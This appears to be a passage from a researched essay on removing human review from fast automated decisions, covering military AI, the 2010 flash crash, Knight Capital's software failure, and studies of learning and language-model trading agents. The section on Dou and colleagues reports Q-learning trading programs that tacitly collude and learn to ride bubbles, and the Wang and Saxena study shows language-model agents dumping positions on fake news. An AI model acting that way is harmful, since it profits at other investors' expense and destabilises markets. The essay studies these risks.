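Military writers often justify removing people from decisions by pointing to an opponent with fewer doubts about doing so. Robert Work made an early version of this argument as US deputy defense secretary. At a public event reported by the Daily Herald, he promised that the United States would not let a machine make the decision to kill, and would give machines authority only over things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He added that "authoritarian regimes" might find autonomous weapons more attractive because these concentrate the power to act in the hands of a few leaders. That motive doesn't depend on speed, since a ruler who distrusts his own soldiers might remove them from the decision even if doing so saved no time.

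Work did not want to remove American commanders. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry*, he told an audience that the purpose was to improve and speed up human control of the forces. But his exception for activities too fast for humans to react to has no fixed boundary. Each time an opponent gets faster, the exception covers more activities, even if no one in Washington changes the policy.

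A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, applies the argument to Boyd's cycle. As in the cycle-time calculation, a person who has to decide holds the whole cycle to human speed, however fast AI makes the rest. An adversary that lets machines decide as well completes the cycle orders of magnitude faster, which turns the human step from a safeguard into a handicap for the side that keeps it. The piece limits this argument to a particular class of decisions. It supports keeping human decision-makers in planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and personnel, and acknowledges that reviewers still catch mistakes that AI is bad at recognising.

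Its main example is software repair. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the announcement of a weakness in a program and the first known attack that uses it. According to the piece, this average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's projections put it below an hour later in 2026 and below a minute by 2028. If a person needs 10 minutes to approve a repair, the review takes less than 1 percent of a one-day window and a sixth of a one-hour window, but ten times as long as a one-minute window. At the averages reached so far, approval is a small part of the problem, and a defender would gain more from finding, testing and installing repairs sooner. At the projected averages, the argument for removing human approval becomes very strong. However, those projections are extrapolations, and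 the average doesn't show how many weaknesses are never attacked.

The figures also compare attackers with defenders, but the argument needs a comparison between a side that kept its human reviewers and one that did not. The Cipher Brief claims that America's adversaries are moving toward machine speed faster than America is, but on the decisive question of whether they will let machines decide, it relies on what they may be willing to do. In a stag hunt, believing that the other side may remove its human check leads both sides to remove theirs. Chinese or Russian planners can make the same argument about the United States, and each side will see the other's preparations as proof.

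Armies already apply the same reasoning to how fast they adopt weapons, as well as to how fast the weapons react. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, told commanders in a memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* to accept "that the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Some of these requirements are paperwork, but others may be the tests that would show whether a system is fit to act without a person.

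### Where speed loses

The most direct reply is that a side that acts quickly and wrongly may lose through its own mistakes. The firm from the start of this section completes 5.7 cycles an hour with human review and 100 without. Suppose each cycle ends in one decision, a correct decision earns 1 point, and mistakes occur in 1 percent of reviewed decisions and 5 percent of unreviewed ones. If a mistake loses 5 points, the firm earns about 5 points an hour with the reviewer and 70 without, so it should remove the reviewer. If a mistake loses 30 points, the firm earns about 4 points an hour with the reviewer and loses 55 without. Unreviewed decisions break even when a mistake loses 19 times what a correct decision earns. Above that, they lose points on average, and making them faster increases the loss.

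Weighing the harm from mistakes against the benefit of speed favours automation for filtering spam, but human review for decisions such as launching a strike on another country, where a mistake may do thousands of times more harm than a prompt decision does good. This holds only if leaving a decision unmade does no harm, which a ship's crew facing an incoming missile can't assume, because waiting may be their worst option. It also depends on the reviewer catching four mistakes in five, since a reviewer who approves without checking adds only delay.

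Reliability may hold back delegation even where speed is valuable. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported on a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026. Experts told Bajak that faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably reduce people to supervisors, especially with large swarms of drones. But the Pentagon still had to work out which technology it could trust enough to use. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre, said the military's AI at the time mostly helped people understand what was going on. The technology has advanced a great deal in the three years since, but commanders still face the same problem, because speed gives no advantage if a weapon fails in combat.

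An adversary can also deliberately make a fast system fail. The Lowy Institute essay mentions that opponents may manipulate autonomous weapons or feed them false data. If they know a system responds without human review, they can try to provoke it into wasting its ammunition or firing on the wrong target. A person who stops to check whether the attack makes sense helps defend against this.

In other settings people want a human decision for its own sake. A court would gain no advantage over other courts by sentencing in ten seconds, and many defendants would not accept a machine's sentence even if it were the same one a judge would have given. In war, the essay raises the question of who would be accountable if a machine fired by accident, and it argues that deterrence depends on leaders who can see a crisis from the opponent's side and step back from it. A country that lets machines make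 such decisions might also lose allies or public support, though those losses would take longer to affect it than losing a battle would.

These replies show that human judgement is valuable, but not all of them show that competition will preserve it. Both games already assume that the rivals would be better off if they both kept the check, and in the prisoner's dilemma they remove it anyway. This is consistent with the essay's warning that states racing for an early advantage will neglect safety. The reply based on accuracy is stronger because a bad decision often harms the side that made it, which gives that side a selfish reason to keep the reviewer. That reason is missing where the harm falls on bystanders, or where customers and voters cannot tell who made the decision.

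Even a side that would bear the whole cost of an accident may take a long time to notice it. The firm with a 5 percent yearly chance of a £50 million accident has about a 60 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. If it does, it will earn £1 million a year more than a rival that kept its human check, and the rival's managers will have to justify the expense to their shareholders.

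## The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Investigators have never shown that anyone intended it. Two US regulators oversee the markets involved, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares. Their staff reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

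The crash began in Chicago, in the market for a futures contract called the E-mini. A futures contract fixes a price now for a deal to be settled later. The E-mini pays out in cash based on the level of the S&P 500 index, so investors use it to bet on the whole US stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day. The E-mini is also the Chicago half of the speed race that Cramton and colleagues measured.

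Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so markets depend on market makers, traders who offer both to buy and to sell. They earn the small gap between their two prices and try not to hold much themselves. When many people are ready to trade, the market is liquid, meaning an investor can sell a large amount without pushing the price down far. One measure of liquidity is the number of contracts traders are currently offering to buy.

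*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser, describes how these offers fell from about 100,000 E-mini contracts at the start of the day to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. Anyone watching the screens would have struggled to notice, because the exchange published only the offers within ten price steps of the last trade, and the offers close to the current price held steady for most of the afternoon.

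### Thirteen minutes

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with share prices already down on worries about Greek government debt, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion in total, to protect shares it already owned. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) quotes a New York Times article in which officials identify the company as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas.

The company told the program to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. For an earlier sale of similar or greater size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

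Because the program sold a fixed share of volume, it sold faster whenever volume rose. This seems cautious because high volume usually means plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth and no new buyer has arrived. Selling 75,000 contracts at 9 percent of volume required total trading of about 833,000 contracts, which would have taken around two hours and 20 minutes at the average pace of the previous three days.

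This is a feedback loop, but it may not sustain itself. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading in the next minute. The program then sells 0.09*m* more contracts the minute after. Its selling grows by itself only if 0.09*m* is greater than 1, so each contract sold has to generate more than 11 contracts of trading. Below that level, the loop only adds to selling that has another cause.

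High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, building a combined net holding of about 3,300. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000, competing with the program for the same few buyers. The price fell about 3 percent in those four minutes. Arbitrage traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares in New York, which spread the fall to the stock market.

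In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another. This was about half of the market's volume, but it added only about 200 contracts to their holdings. The regulators' staff compared the trading to a game of hot potato. The price dropped another 1.7 percent in about 15 seconds, and offers to buy fell to about 1,000 contracts. A person would have needed most of that time to work out what was happening.

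At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. They do this when they calculate that a chain of stop orders would move the price by more than six index points, about 0.6 percent at that day's low. A stop order is a standing instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopens with an auction that sets a single starting price.

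When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to climb. The timing alone does not prove that the pause caused the recovery, since buyers might have returned anyway. The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes afterwards, while the price was rising. The recovery therefore came from the return of buyers rather than the end of the selling. The pause gave buyers time to place their orders before the price could fall further. Because it lasted only five seconds, the quickest of those orders presumably came from other programs rather than people.

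### When the stock traders stepped back

The worst minutes for individual shares came after the E-mini had started to recover. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had set their trading systems to pause if prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. These systems paused at about 2:45 p.m., and staff had to decide whether to resume trading.

Trading firms told investigators that they could not be sure the prices were real. The data might have been faulty, which would have made trading unsafe, or correct because something terrible had happened that they had not yet heard about. They also worried that the exchanges would later cancel some trades, leaving them with only half of a deal. Some firms offered worse prices, many withdrew, and others traded by hand but could follow only a few stocks because volume had risen almost tenfold.

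Each firm had a sensible reason to stop, but together they left the market with few buyers. Shares of the household goods maker Procter & Gamble were down 23 percent at one point and 36 percent a minute later. According to Berman, traders across the market could not find $25 million to buy the stock at the 23 percent discount, though it rose more than 25 percent in the next five minutes. For some stocks, the only quotes left were placeholders, which market makers post at absurd prices to meet a duty to quote at all times, so some sell orders went through at a penny and some buy orders at $100,000.

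By about 3 p.m., after people had checked their data and systems, most prices were back to normal. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 98 percent of the shares traded were sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. That evening the exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 level, which left sales at half price in place.

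This part of the afternoon suggests that giving people more time is not always enough. The firms' automatic pauses gave their staff time to think, which they used well from their own point of view, but prices kept falling because other traders were still selling. The pause in Chicago, by contrast, stopped everyone trading there at once.

### The dispute over causes

The futures dropped sharply before Procter & Gamble's shares fell, Encyclopedia.pub notes. This ruled out the explanation in early reports, that a typing error had created an accidentally huge order to sell the company's shares.

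Regulators needed months to find a better explanation for a fall that had lasted less than five minutes. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out after 12 days, but by Berman's account it contained facts and no real explanations. The final report came out 147 days after the crash. The CFTC collected the E-mini records in a few weeks because one exchange held them all. The SEC needed a dedicated team and about three months to collect the stock market records because every exchange kept them in its own format. Wiener had warned of something similar, that people may not understand what a fast machine has done until long after it has finished.

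The final report concluded that a large automated sale had come when traders were nervous and buyers were few, and that other programs' reactions had made the fall worse. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the business were unconvinced. CME, which runs the exchange, objected that the sale was a legitimate hedge and only a small part of the day's trading. The sale made up no more than about 1.6 percent of the contracts traded that day.

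Daily volume is a poor measure of the sale's size, though, because a seller needs buyers who will keep what they buy. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts, and investors who were adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The program accounted for 35,000 of the contracts sold, more than the gap of 30,000. Without it, buying would have slightly exceeded selling if everyone else had behaved the same. They might not have, but the sale was still large compared with what the market could absorb.

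Critics also pointed out that the program's sales did not coincide with the sharpest price moves. Berman replied that the sales affected prices indirectly, by changing what other traders did, and that this effect took several minutes to spread. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the program only ever waited for buyers to accept its price. In a 2016 study of the program's trading, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which accept the best price on offer.

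Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the fast traders' behaviour using records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, with an identifier for each of more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day but held little, classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders, and called the rest of these accounts market makers. They then measured how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second.

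When prices collapsed, the market makers changed how they traded, but the high-frequency traders did not. Both on ordinary days and during the crash, the high-frequency traders tended to buy just before the price rose and to keep their holdings small. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the two groups together never held more than 6,000, while the program was selling 75,000. So the high-frequency traders had not panicked or turned predatory that afternoon, but they had never been able to absorb a sale of that size.

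This finding shows that the high-frequency traders did not behave unusually, and some people take it to clear them of blame. But it also means that a program can behave exactly as it does on a quiet day and still worsen a crash. Someone who had tested these programs on the three previous days would have found nothing wrong. Berman's figures for the stock market are similarly mixed. The 17 high-frequency firms that the investigators followed there took about as much liquidity as they provided, and they became net sellers along with everyone else.

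Menkveld and Yueshen also argued, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, that arbitrage between the E-mini and the New York fund that tracks the same index may have broken down during the crash. Arbitrage traders normally give a seller in Chicago access to buyers in New York. Without them, the program would have had to find all its buyers in Chicago, where traders were leaving the market.

In 2015 the US authorities added another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel in order to create a false impression of selling pressure. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year. Neither charge required prosecutors to prove that he had caused the crash, and they accused him of using the same methods on many other days, when the market did not collapse. His orders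 may have helped scare buyers away on 6 May, but they cannot explain the crash on their own. The records that Kirilenko and colleagues used left out orders that never led to a trade, so they could not have settled how much his orders contributed.

Most of these explanations can be true together. A large sale took place in a thin market, the usual intermediaries reached their limits, the link to New York may have failed, and false orders may have made conditions look worse. The crash would then have been harder to prevent than one caused by a single trader, because banning any one of these practices might have left enough of the others to cause it.

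### Knight Capital

A software fault at a single firm can also do great damage at machine speed, without any feedback loop between rivals. Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's software went wrong on 1 August 2012.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Until 2003, it used a function called Power Peg, which kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. Knight then stopped using the function but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program without testing whether Power Peg would still stop. In July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused Power Peg's old on-switch for another purpose, but a technician didn't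 install it on one of the eight servers.

When the market opened on 1 August, the switch caused the eighth server to run Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight's staff had much more time to react than people did during the flash crash. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, the firm's system sent them 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read such messages. Senior employees saw a huge position growing as soon as trading began, but it appeared in an account that collected unmatched trades from several sources, so they could not tell where it was coming from.

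They then looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. Suspecting the new software, they removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem much worse, because the old Power Peg code then ran on those servers as well.

The problem at Knight was detected almost immediately after the opening, but it took too long to understand, and the firm had no procedure telling technicians when to disconnect a faulty system. If the loss grew at a steady rate, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. Knight is the clearest example of why the person on duty should be able to stop a system before looking for the cause.

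An automatic limit would have been quicker still. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. It also had a warning the previous October, when traders left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. Its managers fixed that mistake without asking whether other systems could fail in similar ways. The SEC had required brokers to have adequate controls since 2011, but it brought its first case under the rule, against Knight, only after the accident. Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013).

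Knight bore the losses from its own mistake and merged with another firm within a year. The wider market absorbed the shock, although some share prices moved by more than 10 percent. Knight's collapse is therefore weak evidence about rivals provoking one another, but it does show that a kill switch is of limited use to people who are still working out whether they need it.

### Accidents without a culprit

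The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents like these after a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he calls a system complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not expect and its operators cannot see. A system is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, with no slack to stop or work around a failure.

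Perrow expects serious accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex, but a problem in one department rarely spreads to another before someone can fix it. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways that its operators can usually follow. When a system has both properties, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the damage spreads before the operators understand it. He calls such accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they follow from the system's design.

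The 2010 crash fits this description well. Within minutes, a sale in Chicago affected the shares of well-known companies in New York through traders who had no connection with the seller. Perrow also warned that safety devices can add complexity, which is roughly what happened when each firm's protective pause removed another buyer from the stock market. The five-second pause in Chicago helped because it briefly loosened the coupling for everyone.

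Perrow thought such systems were hard to manage because their complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while their tight coupling requires responses planned in advance, and an organisation can't easily rely on both. When Knight's technicians improvised, they spread the fault from one server to eight.

Knight's accident is weaker evidence for the theory, however. It resulted from several small changes that were harmless on their own, but the SEC concluded that a simple check by another technician could have caught the missed server. Calling an accident normal can make it seem less preventable than it was. The theory is also hard to test, because complexity and coupling have no agreed measure and are easy to find after something has gone wrong. Other researchers point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which look dangerous by Perrow's criteria but have good safety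 records.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, applied the theory to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). He argues that even AI systems with a narrow purpose are often opaque, connected to other systems and exposed to competition, so their failures can spread quickly and people may struggle to detect or contain them in time. Such failures can happen even if the AI is neither highly capable nor misaligned. Maas expects some large failures to be inevitable, but he thinks policymakers can use the theory to decide where to add slack before a system is deployed.

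His argument applies best to AI agents that act on one another's outputs without delay. It applies less well to agents whose work waits in a queue, or whose owners can disconnect one agent without stopping the rest. Designers largely choose how tightly to couple AI systems, whereas complexity may be unavoidable in capable ones. However, a firm that adds a delay may lose business to one that doesn't.

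### How far the precedent carries

Nobody controlled the E-mini market during its last plunge, and an automatic rule ended it before any person could. The fund company's staff had more of a chance to intervene, because nine minutes passed between the start of their program and the steepest part of the fall. They had also chosen the program and could have given it a minimum price. Once the programs were reacting to one another, people could no longer intervene.

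Human decision-makers regained control within the hour. Exchanges cancelled the worst trades that evening, and within months the SEC had approved a trial of automatic pauses for individual shares. These responses were possible because an exchange can halt every participant at once, keeps a record of who traded with whom, and can reverse most of the damage, which consists of account entries. Few other settings where AI systems might compete have all three advantages.

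The programs were also simple, and their owners could switch them off. Daly's *The Telltale Trade* calls the fund company's algorithm unsophisticated, and the algorithm's main rule can be stated in one sentence. Many firms stopped their own systems within minutes. No program resisted being shut down, and no firm relied on its program too heavily to pause it for an afternoon. The crash is therefore good evidence that interacting programs can produce a result nobody chose, faster than people can respond, but it barely supports the claim that such a loss of control would last.

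More capable agents would not necessarily repeat this accident. An agent that watched the price would have seen it collapsing and might have waited, as a human seller probably would have. But the stock traders were also watching prices, and the crash spread through their market partly because so many of them saw the same danger and withdrew at the same time.

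## Why automated agents that react alike cause sudden swings

Suppose 1,000 trading agents each place one order, and each is equally likely to buy or sell. If they decide independently, most of the orders cancel out, and the typical gap between buy and sell orders (the standard deviation) is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. If all the agents always do the same thing, the gap is 1,000.

Most of the danger appears long before the agents are identical. If any two of them choose the same side with probability *q*, the correlation between their orders is *ρ* = 2*q* − 1, and the typical gap among *N* agents is

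*σ = √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))*

| Number of agents | Any two agree 50% of the time | 51% | 55% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 17 | 33 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 145 | 318 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,418 | 3,164 | 10,000 |

Two agents that make the same choice to buy or sell 51 percent of the time look almost independent, and someone comparing them would need thousands of trades to notice the difference. But if every pair among 10,000 agents agrees that often, the typical gap between the number buying and the number selling is 14 times as large as it would be if they acted independently.

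People also copy one another and sell together, but automated agents can do it so fast that all their orders arrive before anyone has time to buy.

### Swings shorter than a second

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for very fast swings. They counted a crash when a price fell at least ten times before rising and lost more than 0.8 percent in total, all in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike was a rise that met the same criteria in the opposite direction. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day. On 4 November 2009, for example, shares in the bond insurer Ambac lost 14 percent in 25 milliseconds, about a ninth of the time people need to press a button.

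Shorter swings were much more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000. The sizes of swings longer than a second fitted a power law, meaning that each doubling in size made a swing rarer by the same factor. The fit broke down when Johnson and colleagues included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950.

They interpret the change as the point where machines alone begin to set the price. A chess grandmaster, they note, takes about 650 milliseconds to realise her king is in trouble. They suggest that the limit is lower for crashes because most traders own shares and so react faster to a fall than to a rise.

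This interpretation is plausible, but the price records do not show who was trading. Human reaction times range from a fifth of a second to press a button to several seconds to take over a car, so almost any break in this region would have matched some human task. There were also far fewer long swings than short ones, and a small sample rarely rules out a power law, so sample size may partly explain the change.

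The ten shares with the most swings all belonged to financial institutions. Johnson and colleagues suggest a link to the financial crisis, comparing the swings to tiny cracks in an aircraft before it breaks. A simpler explanation may be that many bank shares had become very cheap. Ambac's fall was only 22 cents, on a share worth about $1.57. Ten one-cent drops take more than 6 percent off a share at that price, but only 0.1 percent off a $100 share, which would have been too little to count as a swing.

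### The crowding model

Johnson and colleagues explain the swings with a model of *N* agents that all watch the last *m* price moves, each recorded only as up or down. If *m* is 3, there are eight possible histories. A strategy specifies what to do after each history. Every agent has at least two strategies, uses whichever has worked best recently, and stays out of the market if none has done well enough.

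The model has 2^(*m*+1) different strategies, which is 16 when *m* is 3 and 8,192 when *m* is 12. With 1,000 agents and 16 strategies, more than 60 agents share each strategy on average, and they buy or sell together even though nobody coordinates them. With 8,192 strategies, few agents use the same one.

When there are fewer strategies than agents, and each agent has two, the standard deviation of the price changes is at least

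*σ = N / √(3 × 2^(m+1)) × √(1 − 2^(−2(m+1)))*

When there are more strategies than agents, it is approximately

*σ = √N × √(1 − N / 2^(m+1))*

For 1,000 agents, the first formula gives swings between about 144 and 204 in the crowded case, when *m* is 3, and the second gives swings of about 30 when *m* is 12. The lower crowded figure, 144, is close to what 1,000 agents would produce if any two of them agreed 51 percent of the time. Quadrupling the number of agents makes the swings four times as large in a crowded market, but only about twice as large in a market with many more strategies than agents.

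The same model can produce a crash without any outside news. Suppose the price has just fallen three times, and the best recent strategy for most agents is to sell after three falls. Their selling causes a fourth fall. The last three moves are still all falls, so the agents keep selling until their strategies lose the advantage they had built up. The price rebounds if strategies that buy after three rises have built up a similar advantage. If each step takes 2 milliseconds, a crash of 25 milliseconds lasts about 12 steps.

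Johnson and colleagues reason that a program that trades within milliseconds has time to use only a little information (a small *m*), so fast programs have few strategies to choose from and many end up using the same ones. People react more slowly but use more varied strategies. This is an assumption, since nobody counted the strategies in the real market.

If the model is right, more variety among the agents would reduce the swings. Adding agents with random strategies would shrink them by up to about 30 percent, and adding agents that do the opposite of the most popular strategies would shrink them to roughly a tenth of their size. However, somebody would have to know which strategies were popular and pay for agents to buy while the price is falling.

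### A single large order

A single trader may be enough to cause a sudden swing. Only a limited number of shares can be traded at each price, and US trading rules protect only the best price on each exchange. With an order type called an intermarket sweep, a trader can take the best prices on several exchanges at once and continue to worse prices without waiting. In a thinly traded share, one large sell order of this type would look like a run of falling prices within a few milliseconds. The price would recover when other traders posted new orders.

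This explanation also accounts for why the shortest swings are the most common. Johnson and colleagues doubt that a rule specific to falling prices is responsible, because crashes and spikes were about equally frequent. Sweep orders could still be a cause, since a large buy order would push the price up just as a large sell order would push it down.

Choosing between the explanations would require records of who sent each order, as Johnson and colleagues partly acknowledge. They would also show whether fast traders caused the swings or limited them by taking the other side. Investigators had such records for the crash of 6 May 2010, but Johnson and colleagues had only prices. Many of the 18,520 swings may therefore show how fast prices can move while providing little evidence that agents react alike.

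### Agents that learn from losses

The agents in the crowding model choose among fixed strategies, but newer agents can learn their own. In the European Central Bank working paper *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested two kinds of AI agent as investors in a simulated fund.

The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can choose between withdrawing now and staying. Withdrawing pays 1. Staying pays an amount that depends on the health of the fund's investments, *θ*, which ranges from 0.4 to 1, and on how many others leave. For every 1 the fund pays out, it has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it sells them in a hurry. If *W* investors withdraw, each one who stays receives

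*2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)*

When *θ* is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves, 1 if 20 investors leave, and 0.79 if 29 leave. An investor should therefore stay if the others stay and leave if they leave. This is true whenever *θ* is between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range everyone should leave, and above it everyone should stay.

The first kind of agent used Q-learning, a form of learning by trial and error. For each level of *θ*, each agent kept one score for withdrawing and another for staying. After each round, it moved the score of the option it had chosen a tenth of the way toward the payoff it received. It chose at random at first, then increasingly picked the option with the higher score. Anand and colleagues trained the agents for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. The agents ended up all withdrawing when *θ* was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was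 above.

The agents did much worse when the fund could fail. In this version, if nobody withdrew, staying paid 2 with probability *θ* and otherwise nothing. The Q-learning agents now withdrew together until *θ* reached about 0.85, even when staying was clearly better. The change should not have mattered, because the average payoff was the same as before.

This happens because an agent learns what staying pays only by staying. When *θ* is 0.8 and everyone stays, staying pays 1.6 on average. If an agent's score for staying starts at 1.6, five failures in a row reduce it to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 for withdrawing. The chance of five straight failures is only 1 in 3,125, but each agent plays hundreds of thousands of rounds. Once its score falls below 1, the agent rarely tries staying again, so it does not find out that it was unlucky. Its withdrawals also reduce what the remaining investors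 earn, which lowers their scores too.

Smaller losses weakened the effect. When investors got back 0.75 after a failure instead of nothing, with the same average payoff, the agents switched from withdrawing to staying at a *θ* about 0.2 lower. Slower learning only delayed the withdrawals.

The other kind of agent used DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anand and colleagues queried the model separately for each investor, with the same instructions and its randomness setting at zero. The risk of failure barely affected these agents, which compared average payoffs. But they disagreed when the right choice depended on what others would do. In their written reasoning, some assumed the others would stay, some assumed they would leave, and some considered both equally likely.

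When Anand and colleagues gave each investor a slightly different estimate of *θ* instead of the true value, the language-model agents all adopted the same kind of rule, withdrawing if their estimate was below a threshold. The Q-learning agents instead stopped acting in unison and settled into a steady pattern of partial withdrawals.

Whether automated agents move together depends on how they make decisions and what information they share. The evidence on language models is narrower, because the main experiments used one model, and each agent made a single decision without seeing the results of earlier rounds. The experiments also did not depend on speed. A run like this would be a problem even if it took a week, but people would then have time to suspend withdrawals.

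### When language models agree

The same alarming news can make language-model agents act alike. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three language models a position in a share and then showed them a fake headline, and all three sold the whole position. They did the same when shown the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its value in 16 minutes in 2000.

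Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made decisions the way these models did. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold everything in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Another test had no false news and simulated a crash the size of the one in 2010. In that test, 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2 to 17.3 percent.

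Part of this agreement comes from the simulation's design, because the agents copy the decisions of a few models. A large fund would also usually split its sale into smaller orders. But small investors might well use the same model with similar instructions and sell everything at once. Wang and Saxena cite another study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair were equally correlated, the correlation would be about 0.68, far above the 0.02 that separates the first two columns of the table.

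Other evidence suggests more variety in how AI models trade. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, a series of four contests in which eight leading models each received $10,000 to trade US technology shares for two weeks. In one contest, Grok made 158 trades while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt. In the latest run, Claude mostly bet on prices rising, while Gemini was willing to bet on them falling.

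Individual owners also add variety. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes a software engineer whose Claude-based agent kept choosing shares in large, established companies, so he repeatedly had to push it toward riskier trades. The article attributes this caution to training on large amounts of conventional financial advice. Owners who accept their agents' default choices may therefore end up with similar portfolios, even without any contact with one another.

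### Cooperation without an agreement

Learning agents can also act together for their own profit. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a few speculators repeatedly receive private news about an asset's value and trade on it. Other investors trade at random or ignore the news, and a market maker sets the price. Each speculator is a separate Q-learning program that uses only the previous price and the asset's previous and current value. The programs cannot communicate.

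The harder the speculators trade on their news, the more they move the price against themselves. Together they would earn most by holding back, but any one of them could gain for a round by trading harder, which makes this another repeated prisoner's dilemma. The programs still learned to hold back, and they earned more than they would have in normal competition.

The programs reached this result in two ways. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the price showed how aggressively they had traded. They held back as long as the price responded moderately to news, and all traded aggressively after a large response. This works like a threat of punishment, although nobody programmed them to do this. In noisier markets, the programs abandoned aggressive strategies after unlucky losses and rarely tried them again. The same lopsided learning made the fund's investors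 withdraw, but here it increased the programs' profits.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, which normally means a secret agreement. The word matters in law, because competition authorities look for communication or shared intent, but it matters less for market stability. In the first case, prices stay fairly calm until one large move causes every program to change its behaviour at once. Aggressive trading in this model brings the price closer to the asset's real value, so the change is not a crash, but it shows that programs can switch together without exchanging messages.

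Later work by the same group links this behaviour more directly to instability. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) reports that Dou and co-authors found that learning agents sometimes fail to coordinate, which steadies prices, and sometimes ride a bubble together. When the agents could plan ahead and many other investors were chasing rising prices, they learned to create bubbles and profit from them.

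### Who uses autonomous agents to trade

Traditional trading programs follow fixed rules that people wrote, but programs that learn are becoming more common. Dou and colleagues mention a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. They also say that leading hedge funds are increasingly adopting AI.

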